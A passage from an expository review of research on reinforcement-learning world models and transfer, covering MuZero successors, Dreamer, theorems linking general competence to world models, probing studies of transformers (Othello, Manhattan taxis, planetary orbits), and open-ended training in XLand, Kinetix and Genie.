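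XTRA first trains a separate "teacher" network on recorded play from each of several games, then trains one network to match all the teachers' predictions. This shared network then learns a new game from 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, while still training on the recordings of the old games. XTRA regularly compares the weight changes that would help each old game with those that would help the new one, and gives an old game less influence if the changes point in conflicting directions.

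The main experiment used five shooting games and five maze games. For each game, Xu and colleagues pretrained the network on the other four of the same type. XTRA's mean score was 23% higher than that of EfficientZero trained from scratch, and its median was 25% higher. The mean gain was 36% for the shooting games and 11% for the maze games. XTRA scored lower in two games, by 18% in Amidar and 5% in Wizard of Wor. XTRA used a larger network than EfficientZero, but enlarging EfficientZero's network in the same way lowered its scores, so size alone does not explain the gain.

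Both pretraining and continued practice on the old games mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained network on the new game alone, the mean gain fell to 4%. When they started from random weights but kept the recordings of old games, the mean was 4% below EfficientZero's. Without the check for conflicts, the score in Demon Attack more than tripled, but the median gain over all ten games fell to 4%.

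The games also had to be related. Pretraining on maze games gave no benefit in shooting games. The network also did not play new games well without training on them. It averaged 23% of the score that EfficientZero reached after its two hours, with results ranging from about 1% in Demon Attack to 74% in Phoenix.

In another experiment, XTRA pretrained on eight varied games and then learned five others. Its mean score was 187% of the human level, compared with 129% for EfficientZero, but nearly all of this gain came from Krull and Assault. Its median score was only slightly higher, at 35% compared with 33%, and in Seaquest it scored 32% less than EfficientZero.

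Xu and colleagues also transferred different parts of the network separately. The representation function alone helped only slightly. Adding the dynamics function produced most of the gain, while the prediction function, which contains the policy, made no significant difference to learning speed. So the agent carried over some knowledge of how one latent state leads to another. Policies were more useful in the Crafter experiments, probably because the agent stayed in the same game, where a habit of exploring the world remains useful when the goal changes. A habit learned in one Atari game may be wrong in the next.

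### One network for many games

XTRA's network was a starting point for learning one new game at a time. It has proved difficult to get a MuZero-style agent to play many games with the same weights. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained UniZero, a version of MuZero that uses a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), on eight Atari games at once. UniZero learned Pong, but its performance in Seaquest and Chopper Command improved at first and then collapsed. Around the same time, many of the network's units stopped responding to their inputs, and the numbers in its latent states grew out of control. The researchers think the easier games dominated the updates to the shared weights and left the network unable to adapt to the harder ones.

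Their solution, ScaleZero, replaces part of the transformer with a set of smaller "expert" networks and a router that sends each input to a few of them. Different games can then rely on different experts, which reduces the conflict. On 26 Atari games, with 100% again representing the human level, the scores were:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 26 separate UniZero networks | 38% | 21% |
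| One UniZero network | 31% | 16% |
| One ScaleZero network | 39% | 16% |

Pu and colleagues interpret the higher mean as a sign that knowledge passes between games. The evidence for this is thin, because the mean rose by only one percentage point, the median fell, and ScaleZero's design differs in other ways from that of the separate UniZero networks. The result does show that one network can learn to play 26 games with little loss on average. On 18 simulated control tasks, a single ScaleZero network also came close to separate UniZero networks, with a mean score of 770 against 787.

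These experiments tested ScaleZero on the games and tasks it had trained on, so they give little evidence of how it would perform on a new game. Sharing weights can save memory and computing power even if the experts learn almost nothing from each other. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) also divides a shared model into modules and presents this as a way to use fewer parameters across many visual tasks.

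### Dreamer

Models that learn to predict observations should retain more of the information a new task needs than MuZero's model does. The best-known are the world models of the Dreamer agents, which train a policy on experience the model simulates.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, which its designers applied to Minecraft with the same default settings they used elsewhere. Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated three-dimensional world. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires a series of tools, each of which helps the player get the next. Every DreamerV3 agent trained in Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, from scratch and without human examples. When the researchers stopped either the reward and value losses or the reconstruction loss from shaping the latent states, they found that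 DreamerV3 relied mostly on reconstruction.

Only the algorithm and its settings carried over to Minecraft. DreamerV3 trained new weights there, including a new world model, so nothing it had learned in other games helped it find a diamond. An algorithm that works without adjustment is still valuable because it saves users a great deal of trial and error. Within Minecraft, the agent also had to cope with a new world in every episode, which is a demanding version of the new-levels problem.

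Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), comes closer to reusing a model. It learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never acted in the real game during training. The researchers first trained the world model to predict the video, then added a policy and reward predictions for 20 tasks. They then improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the model, whose weights stayed fixed during this stage. The policy receives a label for the current task, but the model's predictions of the next frame can't depend on that label, so one world model served all 20 tasks.

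In 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, Dreamer 4 obtained a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model of images and text, obtained the iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues found that imitating human play worked better when the policy started from the world model's weights than when it started from Gemma 3's. Learning to predict video had helped the network choose actions before reinforcement learning began.

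They then tested how far knowledge about actions carries over. Minecraft has an ordinary world, the Overworld, and two others, the Nether and the End, with different landscapes, blocks and items. The researchers trained a model on video from all three but included the player's key presses and mouse movements only for the Overworld. On a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them, its predictions for the Nether and the End reached 76% on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another. The model had applied what it learned about the controls in the Overworld to the other two worlds.

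But the model had seen those places. In an earlier trial, a model trained only on Overworld video made poor predictions when it started from a picture of the Nether. The effects of the controls transferred, but the model had to learn the new world's content from data. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, Dreamer 4 reached 85% and 100% on the same two measures. If these results hold in other environments, large amounts of ordinary video could teach a model about many places, and a small amount of data with actions could teach it how to act in them. Hafner and colleagues propose using web video in this way, but their experiment used only one game.

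### TD-MPC2 and Newt

The TD-MPC agents, which mostly control simulated bodies and robot arms, lie between MuZero and Dreamer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, they learn to predict the reward, the value and the next latent state, so their training resembles MuZero's with self-prediction added. They don't reconstruct the observation. They use the model to plan a sequence of continuous movements.

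Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) reported in *TD-MPC2* that their algorithm achieved consistently strong results on 104 tasks with a single group of settings, much as DreamerV3 works without adjustment. They also trained one agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks that involved different bodies and sets of possible actions, using the same weights for every task. The agent's performance improved with more data and a larger network, but success on the 80 training tasks does not establish that it could do a new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still listed transfer between tasks as an open problem in 2026.

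In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) trained Newt, the successor to TD-MPC2, on 200 tasks at once. Newt receives a description of each task in words, so it doesn't have to discover the goal from its rewards. In the 2026 conference version, Hansen and colleagues report that Newt adapts rapidly to unseen tasks. But Hansen does not expect the released weights to work reliably on new tasks without some fine-tuning, according to the notes that accompany them. Newt's weights, including its world model, are therefore a useful starting point for a new task, as XTRA's were for a new game.

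Planning may not be responsible for even this much. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Newt with MR.Q, a model-free agent. During training, MR.Q learns to predict rewards, the next latent state and the end of an episode, but it uses these predictions only to improve its representation of the current situation, not to plan. After 10 million steps of training across many tasks, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks, and it kept its lead in runs of up to 50 million steps. It also did better on unseen tasks, both before and after a little fine-tuning.

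This resembles the Procgen result, in which the model-free control improved by learning a model that it never planned with. But better representations can't account for all of MR.Q's lead over Newt. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested a version without the encoder, the part of the network that the predictive losses train, and it still matched or beat Newt in the four groups of tasks where they tried it. Some of the lead may come from the shorter training, since earlier work had evaluated agents like Newt after 100 million steps. The evidence that prediction helps is stronger within MR.Q itself, because removing the predictive losses made it significantly worse, even with large networks.

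## Does doing well require learning the true rules?

MR.Q matched Newt without planning, so an agent may not need to use a world model to do well. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that agents can do without such models altogether, because the world is its own best model. But according to two recent theorems, an agent that does well enough at enough different tasks must contain the information in a world model, even if no one designed it to have one.

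### Agents that cope with change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. The paper describes the environment with a causal model, which specifies what each variable affects and how likely each outcome is given its direct causes. An ordinary statistical model records only what tends to occur together.

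Suppose a doctor knows from old records that fever and infection tend to occur together, then moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. If infection causes fever, the drug doesn't change how many patients need antibiotics, but if fever causes infection, fewer patients need them. The records fit both possibilities, so a doctor who makes the right decisions on such wards must have information beyond the records about which causes which.

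Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent decides optimally after each of a set of changes to its environment, its decisions alone are almost always enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its reward. The changes include fixing any variable at a chosen value, shifting it, or doing either some of the time. The agent is told what has changed but has no chance to practise.

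The reconstruction works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a lamp in another room is on 20% of the time, and an agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether it is on. The best guess is "off". An experimenter then forces the lamp on in a fraction q of trials and tells the agent what q is. The lamp is on with probability q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which passes one half at q = 0.375. An optimal agent switches its guess to "on" at that point, so an experimenter who did not know the 20% figure could calculate it from the value of q at the switch.

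If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision affects the reward without changing the environment. This assumption suits diagnosis better than a game, where every move changes the board. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. They also point out that an agent that needs a causal model won't necessarily learn one, since its training data may not contain enough information to identify it.

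### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for environments that the agent's actions do change. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules stay the same. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which is either a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

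Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ for which

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a robot's push opens a heavy door with probability 0.3, and an observer wants to recover this number without touching the door.

1. The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left, then try the door ten times and open it at most k times. Or it can turn right, then try the door ten times and open it more than k times.
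2. The robot's first move reveals which of these it is attempting. The observer notes the move and repeats the offer with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. With k = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so a perfect robot turns right. With k = 3, the chance of at most three is 0.65, so it turns left.
4. The switch comes at k = 3, so the observer's estimate is 3/10.

Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces a complete model of the environment. With ten tries, which correspond to a depth of 21, a perfect robot's estimate can be wrong by at most 0.14. With 1,000 tries, the limit falls to 0.014. Even if the robot succeeds only half as often as the best possible robot, the limit for 1,000 tries is about 0.02. A robot that often fails can therefore still give an accurate estimate if it is competent at long goals.

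The example also helps explain the theorem. Choosing between the two options amounts to betting on how often the door will open, and no agent could bet well at every value of k without some information about that frequency. Real agents, however, may not be competent at goals like these. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

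*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that simpler goals are enough. The robot could choose between trying to open the door on a single try and trying to fail several times in a row. If it chooses three failures over one opening, but one opening over four failures, the door must open on between about 28% and 32% of tries.

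Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose actions partly at random and agents that cannot see the full state. The extension to hidden states defines goals by the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to learn the hidden part of the world. The proof also assumes the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

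### Why the theorem does not cover MuZero

MuZero learns to pursue one goal in each game and doesn't take a goal as an input, so an observer can't offer it a choice of goals. Its behaviour may reveal little about the rules. Suppose the robot only ever wants to get through the door, and time doesn't matter. It should keep pushing whether the door opens 10% or 90% of the time. If time does matter and there is another way round, the robot's choice shows which route is better, but not by how much. MuZero could therefore play a game superbly without meeting the conditions under which the theorem guarantees an accurate model.

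An agent that did meet those conditions could still lack useful knowledge. The bound is loose for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and the agent is perfect at goals of depth 1,001, the permitted error is 0.0014, so the recovered model may treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues also show that pursuing new goals takes less knowledge than adapting to changed environments, because the transition probabilities don't always determine which variables cause which. They prove that an agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it.

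The recovered model describes the environment in which the agent is competent. If the robot trained in a simulator where the door opens 30% of the time, but the real door has a stiff hinge and opens only 10% of the time, the procedure recovers the 30% figure. The theorem is evidence that broad competence requires knowledge of some environment, but for an agent trained in a simulator, that environment is an imperfect copy of the real world.

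### Models that are exact only where the agent goes

An agent's habits limit which parts of its environment it needs to model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model of the environment under every possible series of actions from a "support-restricted" model, which covers only the actions a particular agent might take. The support-restricted model gives exactly the right probabilities for those actions and only marks any other action as unsupported.

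A full model can be far larger than a support-restricted one. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden coin shows heads or tails, and the agent gets an unreliable reading of it after each action. One action tosses the coin again and the other leaves it alone. Suppose the readings are right 80% of the time. After a toss and one reading of "heads", the probability of heads is 0.80. If the agent leaves the coin alone and gets "heads" again, the probability rises to 0.94, then to 0.98, and it keeps rising with each further "heads". A full model needs infinitely many states to track these probabilities. But if the agent always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice, the support-restricted model needs only six states, including one that signals unsupported actions.

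This small model contains no errors, but it cannot be used to predict what would happen if the agent left the coin alone ten times. A trained neural network has the added problem that it usually does not indicate when an action is unfamiliar. It predicts the result of an unfamiliar action just as it does for a familiar one, so MuZero's errors away from its usual play can mislead its search.

### What would count as finding a rule?

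Accurate predictions don't show that a network has learned the underlying rule. Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains why the orbits are ellipses and also applies to a falling apple. Someone who saw only a network's predictions of planetary positions would struggle to tell which of the two it had learned.

Researchers can instead look inside the network for the quantities the rule uses, then alter them and check that the output changes as the rule requires. They can also test the network in situations unlike those in its training, or give it a new task that would be easy for anyone who knew the rule. If a network passed all of these tests, researchers would have little reason to deny that it had found the rule.

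Most experiments of this kind use networks that learn to predict sequences, not agents that learn from reward. They are relevant to world models because world models are also trained largely to predict.

### Othello boards

The best-known positive result comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style network to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without pictures or descriptions of the board. Richens and Everitt recount that a linear formula could still recover the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When Li's team altered this activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in the training data.

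*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such networks also rely on the board when they learn something new. The researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few examples, and checked how it labelled other games. A network that relied on the board would give the same label to two games that had reached the same position by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had apparently not made the network rely more on the board when it learned something new.

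When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A network that only has to predict legal moves can treat two such boards as the same, just as a value-equivalent model can treat two rooms as the same if they lead to the same reward. Networks that scored better on the labelling test also did better at new tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces.

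### The taxi driver's map

An earlier study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), tested whether transformers could learn the street map of Manhattan from taxi rides. Each ride listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. Some networks trained on the shortest routes, some on noisy versions of these, and some on random routes. The most accurate network, trained on random routes, made legal turns 99% of the time. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan. The network's performance also fell sharply when they forced the taxi away from its destination three quarters of the time. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

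In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas overturned this conclusion for the network trained on random routes by showing that it used its map. They found a distinct pattern of internal activity for each of 4,516 intersections. At 99.6% of the intersections they tested, these patterns let them detect the taxi's presence at least 90% of the time. They then edited the activity so that it represented a different intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network chose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and edits that used random intersections produced that move only 8% of the time.

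The network's illegal turns came mostly from losing track of the taxi's location. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's capacity, so they overlap. On long rides far from the destination, the signal for the taxi's true location weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. Training rides had started nine moves from their destinations, while half of the test rides started at least 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location throughout each ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on rides with forced detours rose only from 63% to 72%.

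Intersections with the same legal turns also had similar patterns, like the grouping of Othello boards. Vafa and colleagues had treated such grouping as a sign that a network lacks a proper world model. But the taxi network also had a detailed map, and the grouping even made its errors less harmful, since confusing two intersections with the same legal turns doesn't produce an illegal turn.

The networks trained on efficient routes had no comparable map:

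| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection predicted correctly | Success with forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The networks in the last two rows were the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. Beckmann and colleagues consider the training data the most important influence. A network trained only on sensible routes gets little information about where the other turns lead. The world models that Nam and colleagues trained on an expert's recordings had a similar problem. This suggests that a reinforcement learning agent that quickly settles into good habits may collect poor data for learning the rules.

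The training objective also mattered. Among smaller networks trained on random routes, adding a loss for predicting the next latent state raised the share of correctly predicted next intersections from 82% to 95%. The self-prediction loss that helped MuZero on new Procgen levels works on the same principle.

### Falling apples and planetary orbits

Physical laws are a harder test than a street map, because a law should hold in situations that nobody has recorded. According to *World Models*, programs that generate video from text capture regularities such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but don't enforce physical laws. Even realistic videos are hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall only because the text prompt asked for a falling apple. A stricter test would leave out the prompt, train the program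 on objects moving within a certain range of speeds, and measure its errors outside that range.

Vafa and colleagues chose a simpler problem with a known answer. They simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should have learned the new task easily.

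The network did not learn Newton's law. When the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used software to find the formula that best matched its predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the software found Newton's law every time.

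*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the network's input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring positions were therefore no more alike than the codes for distant ones, and the network never fully learned which positions were close together. Without accurate distances, it could not have calculated a force that depends on distance.

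Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network was given. With 100 positions, linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the result was reversed, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999. Under Newton's laws, a planet's current and previous positions are in principle enough to determine the next one if the time step is short.

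This only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. The simulated planets all orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network had no need to learn how mass affects gravity. Probes also show only that the force can be read from the network, which is weaker evidence than showing that the network can learn to predict forces from a few examples. The researchers limited the network to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They speculate that a network that represents forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

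The networks that were given more positions predicted the orbits themselves more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore have meant choosing one that had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's forces.

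## Does training across many simulated worlds produce general problem solving?

Liu and colleagues' simulated suns all had the same mass, which limited what their network could learn about gravity. Training across many worlds could address limitations like this one. If the layout, the goal and even the rules keep changing, behavior that works in one world stops earning reward in others, so an agent may have to learn how to work out each new world. Several groups have trained randomly initialized agents this way.

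### Learning while the weights stay fixed

A trained network's knowledge is in its weights, which normally stop changing when training ends. An agent with a memory can go on learning after that, because it can act on what it has just seen. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train this ability by giving the agent several attempts, or trials, at the same task. They reset the world after each trial but keep the agent's memory. After the last trial, they move on to a task with different rules.

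Suppose an agent has to make a black cube by bringing two objects together. In half of the training tasks a pyramid and a sphere produce the cube, and in the other half a pyramid and a slab do. The wrong pair vanishes, and nothing tells the agent which task it is in. Without memory, every trial looks the same, so the agent can average at most three successes in six trials. With memory, it can try one pair in the first trial and switch if that fails, which raises the average to 5.5. This behaviour earns more reward, so training favours it. The rules have to vary between tasks, because if the pyramid and sphere always worked, the network could store that fact in its weights and would never need to test anything.

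DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent) learns in this way. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it on tasks with hidden rules, giving it one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds on each task. Like MuZero, AdA learns to predict rewards, values and policies a few steps ahead. One of its test tasks was a harder version of the black cube example, set in a world with steep drops and limited visibility. In its first trial or two, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes reached a dead end. Once it found the right pair, it collected those objects more efficiently in later trials.

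AdA's ability to adapt depended on the design of its memory. Its network can look back over stored records of earlier moments. When the researchers instead used an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, the agent failed to adapt.

### Opponents as a curriculum

An agent learns little from tasks that are far too hard or far too easy. An automatic curriculum keeps tasks at a suitable difficulty as the agent improves. Competition provides one without extra design, because each side's opponents improve too.

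Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested this at OpenAI with a game of hide-and-seek. Each team had one to three agents, in a space with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents could move objects and lock them in place but got no reward for doing so. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare while the seekers could not move. Six strategies appeared in turn:

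1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. Ten million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
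6. Hiders began locking every box before they built.

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Riding a box worked only because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The seekers had found a real rule of their simulated world that its designers had overlooked, but the rule is useless elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues then trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five separate tests, which kept the same objects, observations and actions and changed only the goals. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents that had first explored the same kind of world for a curiosity reward.

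| Test | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Counting boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents that had explored |
| Locking a box, then returning to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Discovering the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Placing boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
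| Building a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly |

The last result is the most surprising, since hiders had practised building shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse general features of how they perceived the scene, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game to carry over. They suggest that agents might learn more reusable skills if they had to apply them in more contexts.

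### Choosing tasks near the limit of an agent's ability

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on 700,000 different games in XLand, a DeepMind system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player and the other players' policies. The goals are simple statements, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent", combined using "and", "or" and "not". The agent sees the world in first person and receives its goal, but it doesn't see its reward or the other players' goals.

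Before using a new task for training, the system has both the agent and a random policy play it ten times. It accepts the task only if the random policy does poorly and the agent usually beats it but rarely scores very well. The thresholds for these conditions change during training. In a simplified version of the system, removing this filter cut the agent's 10th-percentile score, the level it reached or exceeded in 90% of games, by about 65%.

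Other projects rank tasks instead. AdA's curriculum keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, used a simpler measure for their generator of two-dimensional physics puzzles. If an agent solves a puzzle with probability p, the puzzle's "learnability" is

p × (1 − p)

A puzzle the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, and one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09. Puzzles it always or never solves score 0, so the method also discards the many random puzzles that have no solution. The best curriculum seems to depend on the environment. Ranking tasks by estimated shortfall clearly helped AdA, but in preliminary tests on Kinetix, earlier versions of that method did no better than random selection.

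### How far the test tasks were from training

The final XLand agent faced 11,746 test tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 world-and-game combinations with seven policies for the other players. It earned some reward in 95% of them, and Stooke and colleagues concluded that the rest were impossible even for a person. Earning some reward is an undemanding standard, because the agent only had to satisfy its goal for one of the 900 steps in an episode. Its median score was 112% of a reference level based on other trained agents, so it could still have fallen well short of the best possible play.

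None of these games appeared in training, but all used the same objects and relations. The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, some of which the generator could produce only very rarely or not at all.

| Handmade task | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek | The game as a whole, though not its parts | The agent played both and improved as training continued |
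| Reaching an upper floor that has no ramp | Training worlds never cut off a floor in this way | In one example, it made a ramp from a slab |
| Climbing several floors without ramps | It had to build more than one ramp | It failed |
| Reaching an object across a chasm | Training worlds had no places without a way out | It fell in and stayed trapped |

The ramp example is the best evidence of problem solving beyond the training family, but it is ambiguous. The agent threw objects around until a slab happened to land partly on the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been a general habit of moving things around when stuck, though the agent did use the slab once it was there.

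Further training helped much more than it had in hide-and-seek. On a selection of the handmade tasks, the agent began at 39% of the theoretical maximum and reached 77% after 100 million more steps, which took about 30 minutes. Agents trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9% and scored zero on most tasks. The extra training also taught the agent to lead another player to a specific spot, a kind of task it had failed before. The comparison excludes the computing used for the original training, but it shows that the agent had learned something reusable.

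AdA's tasks also vary the rules. Each game can include rules that turn certain objects into others when they are brought together, and the generator can hide all or part of a rule from the player. Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new games from this generator, in new landscapes, and its score rose with more trials on over 80% of them. AdA had trained with at most six trials per task, but it kept improving up to 13 before it stopped adapting. After the researchers trained it with up to 24 trials and a longer memory, it could improve over episodes of more than half an hour.

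On 30 handmade tasks, AdA improved from one trial to the next at least as quickly as human players did. The players reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. They solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. AdA also solved a few that the players could not, probably because those tasks required precise control.

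This comparison covers only the last few minutes of learning. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at its rate of 7.5 steps a second. The people had a lifetime of other experience but far less practice at XLand. The result shows that trial and error can produce an agent that adapts quickly, but only after a very large amount of practice.

Kinetix varies the bodies and machines more but tests a narrower ability. Its puzzles combine circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Matthews and colleagues trained agents on random puzzles for five billion steps, then tested them on 74 handmade ones, including a walker, a catapult and a pinball table. The agents solved most of the small puzzles and some of the medium ones without further training. Progress on the large puzzles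 was slow and uneven, partly because random large puzzles are more likely to be unsolvable.

The generator could in principle have produced every one of the 74 puzzles, even those, such as a catapult, that look quite unlike a random pile of shapes. The agents also received the exact position and speed of each object, and the physics never changed. They therefore had to apply familiar mechanics to new arrangements, but not discover new rules. The general agent did better when fine-tuned with extra practice. It learned difficult puzzles much faster than agents trained from scratch and solved some on which they made no progress.

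### More tasks or more kinds of task?

Bauer and colleagues trained AdA on either 200 million or 25 billion tasks to test whether variety helps. The larger pool produced higher scores on new tasks, especially the harder ones, and larger networks gained more from it. MuZero's results on Procgen levels followed the same pattern. But in both cases the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the gains could come entirely from interpolating between the training tasks.

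AdA did more than memorise. The generator can produce at least 10⁴⁰ combinations of goals and rules, and the larger pool contained 500,000 games, so almost any newly generated game would be new to AdA. It must have learned to recombine familiar parts and to test rules it could not see. But 10⁴⁰ is a poor measure of variety, because it comes from multiplying a short list of parts that includes four shapes, three colours, and a few relations such as touching, holding and seeing. If the rules of a game mention ten objects, adding a fourth colour makes about 18 times as many games but requires no new ability. Adding chasms might barely change the total, yet it would force an agent to learn that some mistakes are permanent.

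The failures suggest that the kinds of elements in the training tasks matter more than the number of ways to combine them. The XLand agent, which had no experience of inescapable places, entered one and got stuck. AdA had almost no experience of using one object to move another and could not do it. In early trials, Bauer and colleagues let AdA watch a person complete a task first. This worked remarkably well in some cases but could not make up for what the training tasks lacked.

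A better experiment would leave out one whole kind of rule, such as objects that change after a certain time, and train agents on five, ten or twenty other kinds. If agents that had seen more kinds learned the missing one faster, variety would be producing broader ability. Bauer and colleagues ran a similar experiment comparing simple and complex sets of tasks of equal size, and found that simple tasks can limit how much a larger network helps. But they tested each agent on the type of task it had trained on, so the experiment could not show whether training on complex tasks prepares an agent for unfamiliar kinds.

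### Worlds generated by a neural network

Each new kind of object or rule in XLand has to be programmed, but a generator that learns from data could supply many more. Clune had suggested building such a generator from neural networks, and Google DeepMind's Genie models partly carry out this idea. They generate a world frame by frame in response to the actions of a person or an agent. Genie 2 turns a single image into a controllable three-dimensional world, and Google DeepMind (2024) presented it as a source of unlimited training environments. Genie 3 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) works from a text description and runs in real time at 24 frames a second.

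Genie 4 followed in October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, users can type changes while the world is running, such as different weather or a new character, and the model also generates sound and speech. The company says that objects collide, water flows and people behave naturally. One example is a crowded Japanese railway station in the 1980s, which would take a lot of work to program by hand. But because Genie 4 builds on Google's Gemini models, an agent trained in its worlds would depend indirectly on human data.

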